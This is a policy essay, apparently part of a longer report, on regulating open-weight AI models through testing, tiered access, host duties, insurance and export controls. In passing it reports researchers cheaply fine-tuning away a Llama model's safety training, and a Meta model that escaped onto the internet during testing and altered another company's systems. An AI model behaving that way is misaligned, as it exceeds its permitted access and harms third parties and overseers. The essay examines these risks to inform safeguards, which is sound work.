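Testing the model as the developer built it is not enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, including by fine-tuning them for harmful tasks, and to judge each model by its worst result.

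The idea has broad support. Thinking Machines, an open-weight developer, argues for safety tests and staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release. MacCarthy argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that Congress should make testing compulsory. The American government's voluntary review apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

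Europe's safety standards for new drones are the closest precedent for similar standards on open-weight models. But regulators can order a faulty drone off the market, and they cannot recall a model's weights once they are released. Drones are also easier to regulate than models, because the standards cover a short list of dangers and few buyers rebuild the product.

Published weights cannot be recalled, and staged release partly makes up for this. Vetted security firms examined GLM-5.3 first, other customers then used it on hosted services, and Z.ai published the weights last. This gave defenders some time, but it did not add meaningful safeguards to the published weights.

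Developers can test a copy of a model without safeguards before releasing the weights. If that copy is too dangerous, they can withhold the weights, a decision that outsiders cannot reverse by fine-tuning. This answers the common objection that tests are pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also remove them from closed models through fine-tuning.

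Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. If a full set of tests cost $1 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million model but 20% to that of a $5 million one. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Amodei answered that rules could be limited to cutting-edge models, and that open models only partly prevent a concentration of power because training and running them still takes a lot of computing. An exemption for less capable models would answer most of the objection about competition. Government testing would help with the rest, and the British and American institutes have already tested a foreign model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public.

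### The free-speech objection

If a rule lets a failed test stop publication, an American developer may challenge it as censorship. The usual precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish. A federal appeals panel held that its source code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection. According to Lawfare, the full court withdrew this opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

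Weights are harder to treat as speech than source code, because programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and therefore a form of "pure speech", so restrictions on them would have to pass the strictest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about California's vetoed SB 1047, calls the free-speech criticism "quite weak".

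Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system even so. This seems sensible, since such protections usually include clear criteria, a deadline for the regulator and prompt court review, which would also help a small developer facing a slow agency.

### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

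MacCarthy would ban models that fail their tests and enforce the ban through the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that rent out servers. *Responsibility follows control* would require less of these websites, which would mainly check where a file came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. Tse and colleagues would have hosts and deployers take over the customer checks and monitoring that the developer of a closed model does itself.

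The record of such measures is encouraging but limited. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and no one had to trace a user. But thousands of those models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. A law could cover both sites, but it would not cover private groups or hosts abroad.

Hosts would also have a lot to check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. At an hour per model, checking them once would take a thousand people about a year. A practical duty would cover only the descendants of a few dangerous models, and hosts would need to recognise these descendants. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

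Critics say that a ban would leave only criminals with the banned models. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and he is right that a law can reduce harm without stopping every offender. But a model is harder to remove from circulation than a gun, because deleting one copy leaves all the others. His comparison with child sexual abuse images is closer. Those are also easy to copy, and the law makes them harder to find and riskier to keep. A similar ban on models would stop ordinary companies and many casual offenders. It would do much less to stop the determined groups that might attempt the worst attacks.

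Gomes warns that restrictions can also lead people to use AI secretly if they have no approved alternative. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is more relevant to employees than to criminals, but small businesses might well react the same way.

When a model is too large for ordinary computers, cloud companies have more control over who uses it than download sites do. A cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, as a payment processor can, but unlike the processor, it may have to look at private data to learn what the customer is doing. The US Commerce Department once proposed reporting rules for cloud services but never put them into effect.

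Gomes would build some of the controls into the chips. A chip could record what it runs and limit large jobs that nobody has approved. This is a clever answer to the copying problem because chips, unlike weights, can carry serial numbers. But existing chips would remain in use for years, and many businesses would object to hardware that reports on them.

### Identifying and licensing deployers

Toh and Jain would make access depend on who the user is. Anyone could anonymously download a limited model meant for learning. More capable models for research and business would require registration, and the most capable would stay on servers that record each use. National AI safety institutes or similar bodies would assign models to these tiers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also suggests that access to some weights might in future be limited to verified users.

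Drone registration is the obvious precedent, but people who break the rules tend not to register. Police can still find them through Remote ID broadcasts, which have no equivalent when someone runs a model on a private server.

Controlled downloads also become more likely to leak as the number of approved users grows. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and the weights leaked online a week later. If each approved user had a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the weights or losing them to a hacker, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with 20 users and over 99% with 1,000. Controlled downloads can therefore work for a short preview among a few partners, but not for thousands of small businesses. Toh and Jain's proposal avoids the problem at the top tier by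 not letting anyone download the weights, so those models would no longer be open-weight.

Licensing might work better if it applied to risky activities, regardless of which model a deployer used. A company that uses AI to control industrial machinery has premises an inspector can visit. It would also have a reason to get a licence, as commercial drone pilots do, because its customers could ask to see one, but an anonymous fraudster would operate without one.

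### Liability and compulsory insurance

Gomes treats liability as one of four layers of protection, alongside hardware, software and institutions. Liability gives businesses a reason to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse. It also fails when a business cannot pay, a problem that compulsory insurance could reduce.

The Dublin firm with the home-repair chatbot had €50,000 to pay for an injury that cost €600,000. If the chance of such an injury were one in 500 each year, a premium of €1,200 a year would cover the expected loss. A firm earning €400,000 could afford that even after the insurer added its own costs, and the injured subscriber could collect the full €600,000.

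Germany already requires insurance for drones, and drone insurers can estimate fairly well how much damage a small aircraft can do. AI insurers would have few past claims to go on, and a customer could change the model after buying the policy. Insurers could reward care by asking for test results and charging more for a model that performed badly. Someone would also have to check that deployers were insured. Number plates make this easy for cars, and for AI, cloud companies or payment processors could ask business customers for proof. People using AI for crime would not buy a policy, and no insurer could cover the cost of a pandemic.

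A stricter rule would make developers insure against harm from every copy. Carmakers can add the cost of liability to the price of each car, but a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise and does not know how many copies exist. Large companies might accept this cost, while universities and startups would probably stop publishing weights. A negligence rule would harm competition less, because the developer would pay only if it had skipped reasonable tests or ignored their results, both of which it controls.

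### Export controls and releases abroad

According to Lawfare, the United States first applied export controls to an AI model in June 2026. The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards. It is still unclear whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export, according to the Harvard Law Review.

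The order could work only because the models were on Anthropic's servers. The next day, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, but it gave foreign customers an alternative that no American order could turn off.

Governments have also used trade controls against NSO and the makers of drone parts, with modest results. Customs officers can at least stop a shipment of engines, but Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Khawam thinks digital controls can still help at the right chokepoints.

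Chips are the most promising of these, and Amodei wants to stop selling advanced ones to China. But smuggling weakens such controls. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Even well-enforced controls would only slow the training of future models, since people can already download the current ones.

The same difficulty affects every American proposal to restrict publication. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer competitors. *Responsibility follows control* would block a release only if that reduced the danger rather than just moving it to another country.

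MacCarthy would require safety tests for any model offered on the American market, partly to gain leverage over China. That leverage may be smaller than he hopes, because Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use. Losing them as users would reduce the developers' influence but have little direct effect on their income.

China may limit open-weight models for its own reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". The same month, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on open weights. The draft Beijing published in October exempts technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports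 amid US rivalry* (2026). Amodei thinks the US and China could still cooperate against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten both.

### Societal adaptation

Restrictions on models also get weaker as models become cheaper to build. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability could fall about 1,000-fold in five years. A model that cost $100 million would then cost about $100,000, and regulators would have to supervise far more developers.

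Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does without trying to limit its spread. They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The company can make the staff's contact details harder to find, so fewer emails arrive. It can require a second person's approval to open sensitive files, so fooling one employee is not enough. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, which makes stolen files less useful to whoever buys them.

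People on both sides of the July dispute can support this. Thinking Machines promises to help defenders prepare, and the signatories of the letter see open models as one of the defenders' tools. Tse and colleagues would consider a society's defences when deciding whether a model is safe to publish, so a release that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once hospitals and banks have fixed their software.

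WhatsApp's plan to make iPhone users update vulnerable software works this way, as do the nets that catch drones over stadiums. But WhatsApp can require all its users to update at once, while a small water company may depend on old software that nobody maintains. Protection is harder still in biology. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whatever AI model the customer used, but unless every supplier screens, a customer refused by one can try another.

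Adaptation also makes potential victims, such as banks, pay for better security, while the developer whose model made the attacks cheaper pays nothing. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure. If developers and cloud companies funded such a scheme, victims could collect without first finding the attacker. But careful developers would subsidize careless ones unless contributions depended on how well each had tested its models.
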